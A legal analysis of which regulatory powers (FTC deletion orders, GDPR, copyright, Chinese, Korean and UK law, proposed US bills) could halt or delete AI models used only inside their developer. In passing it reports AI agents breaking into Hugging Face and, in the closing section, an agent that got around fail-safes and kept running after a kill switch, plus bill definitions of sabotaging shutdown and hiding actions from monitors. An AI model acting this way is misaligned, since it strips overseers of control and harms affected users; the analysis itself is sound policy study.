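The Department of Justice, suing on behalf of the FTC, said WW (formerly Weight Watchers) had marketed its weight-loss service Kurbo to children as young as eight. Under the settlement, WW had to delete a model even if it had lawfully collected most of the data used to train it, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that destroying models might become a standard penalty even where their use "is not the real issue". Locke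 Lord (2024) lists similar orders against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, and Edmodo, an education platform.

The Rite Aid case is the closest precedent for internal use. The company bought face recognition systems from suppliers and used them in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused people whom the software had wrongly matched. The harm came from how Rite Aid used the technology. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the order combined destruction of the models with a five-year ban on using any such system in its shops or online. For an internal frontier model, the equivalent would be a deletion order and a restriction order against the same company. However, the Rite Aid order protected the shoppers on whom the company used the system, and an internal research agent may have no equivalent group.

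### Would a court uphold such an order?

No company has tested the remedy in a contested case. Cambridge Analytica defaulted, and the other three agreed to their orders. In Cambridge Analytica, the FTC relied on Supreme Court decisions that let it frame an order broadly enough to prevent similar violations. Mintz quotes Rebecca Slaughter, a former acting chair of the FTC, describing the power as one to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

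A frontier developer would have a strong reason to fight a deletion order in court, because it might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run in which the unlawful data made up a tiny share. It would argue that deleting the data, paying compensation and changing its practices would fit the violation better. The FTC would answer that these steps let the company keep the benefit of breaking the law. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringing training data, argues similarly that once a model has learned from the data, requiring the developer to delete only the source files rewards the infringement. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) adds that deletion orders strengthen deterrence, because a company that once risked a small fine now risks losing a vital asset.

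Both arguments for deletion are sound, but they are strongest when the unlawful data was essential to the model. Everalbum, for example, needed faces to build face recognition. A language model trained on trillions of words would probably have turned out much the same without one stolen collection, so the developer would have gained little from the violation and a court might well find deletion excessive.

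Compliance is also hard to check. The FTC relies on the company's sworn statement, but Perez points out that a company can copy weights quickly and that further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. The Cambridge Analytica case justifies the concern. Kogan and an affiliated company had earlier certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, but Phillips found that others still had it. The FTC does have some means of checking, though. Everalbum's order, which lasts at least 20 years, lets the agency demand records at ten days' notice and interview staff who agree. Such an order would give a regulator more regular access to a developer's internal work than any state AI law now requires.

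### When the danger is the model itself

If the training data is lawful and the FTC is instead worried about what the agents do, both of its main legal theories are hard to apply.

A company acts deceptively if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An internal model has no customers, so the company makes few claims about it. The FTC could look for a more general claim, such as a statement to users that the company isolates its experimental agents from the systems holding their data. If that claim was false, the FTC could act without showing that anyone had been harmed. But the obvious remedy would be an order to stop making the claim or to make it true, rather than to delete the model.

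The FTC's power over unfair practices suits a dangerous model better. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Agents that break into a platform and expose its users' accounts could meet this test. The FTC has used this power for years against companies with poor data security. Unlike the Justice Department under the computer-crime statutes, it would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. It could also act before an injury occurs, because the statute covers practices "likely to cause" one. However, a court would want evidence about a particular practice and its probable victims, and a general fear that automated research will go wrong would not be enough.

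Even if the FTC proved unfairness, the reasoning behind its deletion orders would not apply to a model that hacked another company. The FTC made Everalbum destroy its models because they were the product of unlawful data collection. The hacking model would instead be the means of the violation, so the FTC would have to justify deletion as a way to prevent another one. Banning the developer from giving agents internet access without specified controls would do this at much lower cost.

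The FTC would also have to draft the order precisely. In *LabMD* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security, because the order set only a standard of reasonableness and did not specify what the laboratory had to stop doing. An order to run internal agents "safely" would have the same defect.

The FTC has little financial leverage over a first breach of Section 5, because it generally cannot obtain civil penalties for one. WW and Kurbo paid a penalty because they had broken the children's privacy rule. A company that breaches an FTC order faces penalties that currently exceed $50,000 per violation.

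### The 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An official told ABC News that it concerned unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The Cato Institute cites reports that the investigation covers the attack on Hugging Face.

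On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that the investigation covers METR, which examined both companies' incidents. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

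The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable if the test leads to a hack. He also said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. Treating the hack as the company's own conduct would prevent the company from blaming an independent machine. It would also make the case more ordinary, because if the agents did what their developer told them, the fault lies in the instructions and the test environment, and the model needs no special remedy.

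In early October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action could follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). By early November it had announced no formal action. The FTC's demands may matter more than any order, because they do not depend on whether a model has been released, and the term "safety incidents" is broad enough to include those caused by internal models. A separate lawsuit by eight state attorneys general, mentioned in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, but that case is about minors and ChatGPT, which is a released product.

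### What a European privacy authority can order

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A company that trains a model on names, messages or photographs is processing them, whether or not it releases the model.

Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, national data protection authorities can, among other things, order a company to bring its processing into line with the regulation, impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", or order the company to erase data. In a 2024 case from Hungary, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody affected has asked for it. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover, more than the maximum for model providers under the AI Act.

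Italy's authority, the Garante, has used the power to restrict processing most often against AI services.

- In February 2023 it restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. It fined the developer €5 million in 2025.
- In March 2023 it did the same to ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to training. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.
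- In January 2025 it restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after the companies behind it claimed that European law did not apply to them.

All three orders protected users in Italy, and the companies could comply by blocking those users. The models kept running elsewhere. An internal model has no outside users to protect, so the authority would have to base a similar order on protecting the people whose data was used in training.

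In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using European users' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend processing of posts collected between May and August, and the commission ended the case in September when X made the commitment permanent. The dispute was about training, so it could have arisen over a model that X never released. But X's undertaking covered the posts, and no public account suggests that X had to delete a model already trained on them. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

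### When does a trained model count as personal data?

An authority can order the erasure of personal data, so a developer will argue that a trained network is only a set of numbers, not personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data and that unlawful training therefore does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

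The European Data Protection Board disagreed in part. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at Ireland's request, it said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. To establish that a model is anonymous, the developer must show that people are very unlikely to extract the training data from it directly or to obtain that data through ordinary queries, even by accident, given all the means they could reasonably use.

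The board recognised that the answer can differ between a model open to the public and one that only employees can use, since fewer people can attack an internal model. That helps the developer, but its own staff may hold the weights and training data and use versions without output filters, so they could extract far more than a customer could. The argument from limited access holds only if the company also limits what its staff and agents can do.

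The opinion states that if the model contains personal data, an authority may order the company to erase the unlawful part of the training data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. According to the opinion, if the company has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation. An authority could still fine the company for the training.

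An option between these two outcomes is to remove one person's influence from a trained model. Computer scientists have not settled what this would require, and *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* (2024) notes that researchers have proposed several competing definitions of an algorithm that respects deletion. A developer that could show its method worked would have a good argument for an authority to accept it instead of erasure.

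### Copyright

A company can infringe copyright by making a copy that never leaves its servers. In June 2025, in a dispute between Anthropic and a group of authors, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that training on books was fair use, a US exception for some unlicensed copying. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though nobody outside Anthropic could read it.

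Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court impound infringing copies during a case and, in its final judgment, order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". The court can do the same with articles used to make the copies, such as moulds, master recordings and film negatives. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) identifies two ways to apply this to a model. A court could treat the model as an infringing copy because it has memorised protected works, or as an article with which someone *may* reproduce them, even if nobody has. The second argument would suit an internal model, since the copyright owner would not need to find an infringing output that reached the public.

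The paper also calls deletion an "exceptionally harsh remedy", because it wastes all the computing power used in training. A court does not have to order it. If the model is useful for many purposes, the court could instead ban outputs that copy the works, or order the developer to put the model in storage until it obtains a licence. If training was fair use, as Judge Alsup held, the model is probably safe from deletion unless it has memorised the works.

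No court is known to have ordered a developer to destroy a generative model on copyright grounds, though copyright owners have asked for it. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times demanded the destruction of every model and training set that incorporated its work. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors required it to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. Warner Music came closer to winning deletion in its November 2025 settlement with Suno, which makes AI-generated songs. Suno agreed to retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones. But retiring a model from a service does not necessarily mean deleting its weights, and a company could keep using it internally unless the contract forbade it.

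European courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it stored none of the pictures used to train it. The Munich court's reasoning could support a claim in Germany to have a model destroyed, which German law allows unless destruction would be disproportionate. But copyright is territorial, so a German claim would be difficult if the company keeps the model only in California.

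Private parties can agree to stronger remedies than a court would impose. In 2022 the analytics company hiQ ended a scraping dispute with LinkedIn by accepting an injunction that required it to destroy LinkedIn data and its own source code, as Perez records. The case depended on LinkedIn's terms of use, and contract law, too, can apply whether or not a company supplies a product.

### A worked case: Use B and the stolen messages

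Suppose the Californian company also offers a free keyboard app in the United States and Ireland. It promised users that the app would not record what they typed, but the app recorded their messages and the company trained its unreleased model on them. The messages make up 2 percent of the model's training text. The research agents of Use B now run on that model in California.

The FTC has a simple deception case because the company broke a promise to its customers. The agents' work and location do not affect that case. If the company settled on Everalbum's terms, it would have 90 days to destroy the messages and the model. If it refused, the FTC would have to justify the deletion order in an appeals court, where the company's best argument would be the 2 percent share. The FTC could answer with evidence that the model learned something from the private conversations that it did not learn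 from the rest of the data. California's attorney general could also ask a court for deletion under the state's unfair competition law, but would face the same argument about proportion.

**Ireland's Data Protection Commission** could act too. The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever its servers are, whereas the AI Act probably does not cover the model in Use B. The commission could ban further use of the Irish messages, order their erasure and fine the company. Before acting against the model itself, it would have to test whether someone could extract the messages from it. If someone could, and the company could not remove the messages, the commission could order it to erase the model or, more cautiously, to stop using the model until the company had retrained it. In an urgent case the commission could go to the High Court, as it did with X.

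The company might claim the GDPR's exception for scientific research, which can defeat an erasure request if deletion would seriously impair the research. It would have difficulty qualifying if its agents were building a commercial product, and the claim would be weaker still if the messages were taken by deception.

**Copyright** would add little. The users own the copyright in their messages, but an American author must normally register a work before suing, and almost nobody registers text messages. If the company had taken books or news articles, a publisher could ask a court to order destruction under section 503.

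An order may also cover the next model, depending on the order's wording and how the company made that model. The term "successors" in FTC orders refers to companies that take over the business, not to later models.

| How the company makes the next model | Everalbum wording: "developed in whole or in part using" the data | Cambridge Analytica wording: work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it | GDPR erasure |
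|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the same network further | Covered | Covered | Covered if the messages remain extractable |
| Trains a new network on the old model's answers | Arguable | Probably covered | Covered only if messages pass into the new network |
| Has the agents design a new network, trained on lawful data | Probably not covered | Covered on a literal reading, but a court would probably refuse | Not covered |

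The last row is the most realistic for research agents. Read literally, the Cambridge Analytica order would cover everything the agents had produced, including training code, experimental results and perhaps code in the company's products, because all of it would partly originate from the stolen messages. Few judges would order a company to destroy all of that. But if the order covers only the first model, the company keeps a better successor, which is what it most wanted from the agents. The 90-day deadline makes this worse because a successor could be finished before the first model has to be deleted. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on three models whose training had ended within about three months.

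A regulator could avoid part of the problem by first asking for a freeze on using the model or its output in new training runs during the case, and by requiring the company to keep records of which models had contributed to which. The freeze would restrict the research agents directly, but only until the dispute over the data ended. The company could end its legal exposure by retraining the model on the 98 percent of the data that was lawful. The new model would probably be about as capable and dangerous as the old one, and the agents could return to work with the same permissions.

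## Do the laws of China, South Korea and the United Kingdom reach internal models?

None of these three countries has a law designed to stop a model that is used only inside its developer. China's main AI rules expressly exclude such models. South Korea's AI Basic Act contains a safety duty that may apply to them. The United Kingdom has no AI statute, but some of its general powers do not require a model to be supplied to others.

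Suppose the invented Californian company opens offices in Shanghai, Seoul and London and gives staff there its coding assistant (Use A). The research agents (Use B) and the test version (Use C) stay in California.

### China

China regulates generative AI mainly through interim measures that took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with six other authorities, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that study, build or use the technology themselves but "have not provided" generative AI services to people in mainland China, in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*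 (2023). The measures thus expressly exclude purely internal use, while EU lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act's market-based definitions cover it.

The measures do not define "public", and Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) warns that a broad interpretation could make the limits of the exclusion unclear. A model opened to thousands of invited testers might count as a public service, but an assistant for a company's own employees almost certainly would not.

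If the company also runs a public chatbot on another model, the internal model would still be outside the measures, though less obviously. Read literally, the exclusion would not protect this company, because it covers organisations that have not served the public. But Article 2 also limits the measures to the use of AI to provide services to the public, and the internal model is not used for that.

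The enforcement powers have the same limit. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections of their services and explain their training data and algorithms. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, Article 21 lets the authorities suspend "the provision of the related services". If a model serves nobody outside the company, there is no such service to suspend. Article 7 applies before release, because it requires providers to train on lawfully obtained data, but it does not cover what a model might do inside the company.

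Later rules have not closed this gap. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a study of the South Korean Act, the law professor Park (2026) notes that China has regulated particular applications, such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and thinks a general Chinese AI law is unlikely. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article states a policy and gives no authority the power to halt a model. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI but is not binding. No binding Chinese rule on agents or frontier risk is known to cover models that a company uses only internally.

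The older parts of the Cybersecurity Law are more useful to a regulator. They apply to "network operators", which include anyone who owns or manages a network in mainland China, whether or not they sell anything. If officials at provincial level or above find a serious security risk in a network, they can summon its operator's managers, who must then remove the risk as instructed. Officials could use this power to make a Chinese developer disconnect dangerous agents. But the power was written for insecure networks, so a developer could object that its network was secure and that the danger came from the model.

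Chinese law also regulates research itself. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, prohibits research that endangers national security or violates scientific ethics, and the responsible authority can order the organisation to correct it. Under ethics rules issued in 2023, outside experts must review certain projects before they start, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A developer in China building autonomous research agents might have to go through this review even if it never planned a product. But the developer's own ethics committee initially decides whether a project needs outside review, and the wording of the rules fits a self-driving vehicle better than an agent that writes training code.

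### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to a commentary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and excludes AI developed or used solely for defence or national security. The Act has no exemption for scientific research or for testing before release, according to *Korea's New AI Law* by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. A developer in Seoul therefore could not rely on the research exemptions available under the EU's AI Act.

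The Act's duties fall on two kinds of "AI business operators". The first is a developer, defined as a person who "develops and provides artificial intelligence" in the English text quoted by the technology trade association CCIA (2025). The second offers products or services that use someone else's AI. A laboratory that has never supplied AI to anyone is neither, so the Act does not apply to it.

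For a company that sells one model and keeps another to itself, the answer depends on Article 32, the safety duty for the largest systems. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The enforcement decree limits the duty to AI that meets three conditions:

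- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same scale as California's threshold;
- it uses the most advanced technology;
- it could have a broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

In the translation that Park reproduces, Articles 31, 33, 34 and 35 all apply when an operator provides AI or intends to, but Article 32 does not include this wording. A regulator could argue that a company becomes an operator by selling any AI in Korea, and must then manage the risks of every system above the threshold, including those it uses only internally. Article 32's reference to the entire lifecycle supports this reading, since much of a system's lifecycle comes before its release.

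A developer would reply that "develops and provides" refers to the same AI, so a company is not legally the developer of a model it has not provided. The government's general approach favours this view. In January officials said that the Act applies to providers of products and services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, also describes the duties as applying when an operator provides high-performance AI.

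A ministry guideline goes further and excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products. But it interprets the category of companies that use someone else's AI, in the context of high-impact uses such as recruitment, so it does not settle a developer's position under Article 32. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* also notes that the ministry's guidelines are not legally binding. The Act's wording leaves room for the wider reading, but the ministry has so far tried to narrow the Act, which Park describes as its main strategy.

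In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a binding notice to implement Article 32. BSA, a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes and criticises the draft in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). Under the draft, all computation related to training, including fine-tuning, counts towards the threshold unless it made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities. A model that a company keeps improving for its own staff could therefore cross the threshold without being released.

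The draft also requires an operator to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause and the harm within 15 days. An incident includes any case in which a malfunction or similar cause actually infringes someone's life, body or fundamental rights. BSA objects that this definition is very broad because fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property. That breadth could be useful for internal models. If escaped agents exposed the accounts of a Korean platform's users, the developer might have to report it, which California's law would probably not require. BSA wants the ministry to wait for a working group that is reviewing the whole Act, including whether Article 32 should apply to models or to systems.

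Article 40 lets the minister investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as one to suspend a service that threatens safety, but that would not cover an internal model, which is hardly a service. Under Chambers's description, the minister would first have to show a breach of Article 32, such as running a covered model without a risk assessment. The minister could then argue that the breach continues for as long as the model runs, and order the company to suspend it until the assessment is finished. Once the company had finished the assessment and reduced the risks, the minister would no longer have a violation on which to base the order.

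South Korea's sanctions are weak. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,300, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry has promised to defer most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Park writes that no Korean model had reached the threshold at the time and that probably only a few American ones had. Any order would therefore almost certainly target an American company, and he says Seoul weighs such companies' views carefully because of its alliance with Washington and the risk of trade disputes.

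### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, so neither supplying a model nor using it internally triggers an AI rule. A 2023 government white paper, quoted by Park, proposed to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications" and left the work to existing regulators. The AI Security Institute, a unit of the science and technology department, tests models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. It cannot demand access to a model or order anyone to stop using one.

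In July 2024 the UK government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations. A bill would cover internal models only if its requirements were triggered by something other than placing a model on the market.

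The UK's most drastic option is to use emergency powers. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen. An emergency can be an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare through loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of communications, energy or health services. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and provide for the destruction of property, so they could authorise a restriction order or a deletion order against a model in the UK, even if its developer had never released it.

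Ministers can make regulations under Part 2 only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate and the measures are proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. No government has used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers might be able to use it if AI agents were disabling hospital networks and their developer could not stop them, but a worrying test result would not be enough.

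**The National Security and Investment Act 2021** lets ministers review deals that give someone control over a company or an asset. The Act defines assets to include algorithms, source code and other valuable information, so model weights should qualify. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A minister can require or forbid almost any step needed to deal with a national security risk, and a company that disobeys can be fined up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover.

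The Act applies when someone acquires control. It might cover a Californian parent giving its British subsidiary the weights of an unreleased model, because it can apply to reorganisations within a corporate group. But a developer that trains a model and uses it itself has made no acquisition in the ordinary sense. The minister can also address only risks that arise from an acquisition, and the danger that agents will escape arises from running them.

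**Data protection law** has already been used against a purely internal system. In February 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, and to destroy the biometric data it did not legally have to keep. The regulator could act in the same way against a coding assistant that recorded and scored engineers unlawfully. As with the privacy orders in other countries, the power depends on how the company handles personal data.

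Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 could reach internal models because it applies whether or not a product is supplied to anyone. Employers must protect people outside the company from risks created by their business, and an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can prohibit it immediately, without going to court first. Most cyberattacks, including one like the attack on Hugging Face, would not meet the injury condition, but agents that could interfere with medical or industrial equipment might. No inspector is known to have used this power against an AI model, and an inspector who did so would need technical advice that the safety inspectorate may not have.

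### Which country comes nearest?

| Use | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coding assistant, including local staff | Excluded from the AI rules; network security duties cover the Shanghai office | Arguably covered by Article 32 | No AI rule; data protection law covers the handling of staff data |
| B. Research agents in California | Outside | Covered only if Article 32 applies and the agents affect the Korean market or users | Outside, unless they cause an emergency in the UK |
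| C. Test version in California | Outside | The same as B, with no exemption for testing | The same as B |

South Korea comes nearest to covering all three uses. Its safety duty applies throughout a system's life, with no exemption for research and testing, and a named minister can order a company to stop a breach. To escape the law for Use A, the company would have to win the argument about "develops and provides". Uses B and C raise the further question of whether work in California affects the Korean market. The minister could cite the next model, which the company plans to sell in Korea, but would have a much stronger case if the agents had already broken into a Korean company.

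The British powers are stronger, and one of them extends to destruction, but they apply only if there is an emergency, an acquisition, misused personal data or a risk of physical injury. Moving the company's research agents to London would not necessarily meet any of these conditions. Moving them to Seoul would remove the territorial objection to Article 32 and leave only the dispute over the definition. The company could still weigh a fine of about $20,000 against the value of the agents' work.

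## What powers over internal use have been proposed?

Members of Congress, the state of California and Anthropic have each proposed a power to stop a frontier model. Two of the proposals explicitly mention internal use: the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, and a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting in Congress. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Is internal use named? | Who orders the halt | Trigger | Role of the courts | Status |
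|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | No; the ban covers access outside the developer | Nobody; the ban is automatic | The developer stays out of a federal testing programme | No special role | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | No | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has already happened, outside testing | Review after the order | In committee |
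| FRONTIER Act (House) | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Review of final orders, not provisional ones | In committee |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft (Senate) | Text not public | Federal government, details unknown | Unsafe models, details unknown | Unknown | Talks stalled in late September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, in a clause that bars other agencies | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, from three listed causes | A judge decides first | Circulating since October 2026 or earlier |
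| California report | Not in press accounts | State officials | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing human control | Review after the order, which a court can suspend | Recommendation only |

Members of both parties introduced the two House bills on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in August (PolicyRisk, *AI Kill Switch Act*), and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that has not passed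 when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a member would have to introduce it again.

The Senate draft comes from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Ted Cruz, also a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Semafor described it as the only viable bill before 2027. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators could introduce anything before the November elections.

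### Which proposals cover a model nobody outside can use?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and forbid developers that do not take part to deploy their systems. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could stay out of the programme and keep using its model internally without breaking the ban. Developers would also have a separate duty to take part and hand over information, whether or not they deploy, so the department might still learn that the model exists. The department could fine a company that refused, but could not order it to stop using the model internally.

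How the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would treat internal models is less clear. The bill applies to a "covered entity", meaning a company that operates a "covered technology", makes "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It therefore does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing, however capable its model.

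The text supports two readings for a company that sells one model and keeps another for internal use. It defines a covered technology as any AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, which would include most internal frontier models. The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to stop running "a covered technology of such covered entity". Under the literal reading, the Secretary could order a developer that qualifies through its released model to shut down its unreleased one. The developer would argue that the words "such technology" make it a covered entity only for the product it sells. The literal reading seems slightly better, because the drafters wrote "a covered technology" in the list of orders when they could easily have referred to the technology sold.

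The Secretary would also update both definitions by rule every year and could try to remove the condition about third parties. A developer would have a good case against removing it, because the Supreme Court held in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994) that a power to "modify" a requirement did not let an agency abolish it, and a power to "update" is hardly broader.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties. Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The power has no minimum revenue requirement, so it would apply to a well-funded laboratory without a product, which the state laws in force largely do not cover. The laboratory would also have to report critical safety incidents and could be fined for failing to do so, which it could not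 be under those state laws.

The bill's definitions could exclude some internal models. A frontier model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court read similar words in an arson law to require active use for commercial purposes. Research agents that build a company's next product would probably meet that test. A model still under evaluation, which nobody uses for work, might not, even though the bill is clearly meant to cover development.

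Anthropic's draft bill has not been published and is known only from press reports that follow a Politico article of 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's "release or use", while the clause that restrains other agencies lists development, deployment and internal use. "Use" presumably includes internal use, but the phrase does not mention development. If the final text keeps this difference, it is doubtful that a judge could halt the training of a new model.

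California's Government Operations Agency published its proposal, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials could order "a model" halted and that developers would have to meet safety standards throughout development. That wording would cover internal models, though it doesn't mention them specifically. The proposal would also limit automated AI research, which is what the agents in Use B do.

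In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said models need more examination before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The ban would apply even if the developer released nothing, but it would not create a power to stop a particular model.

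### How much danger is enough?

The FRONTIER Act takes its concept of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, with the same thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and much the same causes, including evasion of control.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which may be broader than the drafters intended. The words "present or impending" describe the risk, not the disaster, so a model that creates a material risk today of a disaster that might happen in three years arguably presents a "present" risk. On that reading, the emergency power would apply even when no disaster is near. A developer would reply that Congress chose the word "imminent" for a reason, and the Supreme Court did consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The drafters could settle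 this by defining "imminent" by when the harm is expected.

Anthropic's draft has the same figures and a shorter list of causes. The reports mention a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls, but not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons included in the House bill. The Senate draft may have a different emphasis from both, since Cruz described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

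The AI Kill Switch Act has much lower thresholds, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. They also include cases where a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or accesses its own weights without permission, even if this causes no damage. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent got around several fail-safes and kept running after staff used a "kill switch", until somebody stopped it manually. Under this bill, that could be enough for an order.

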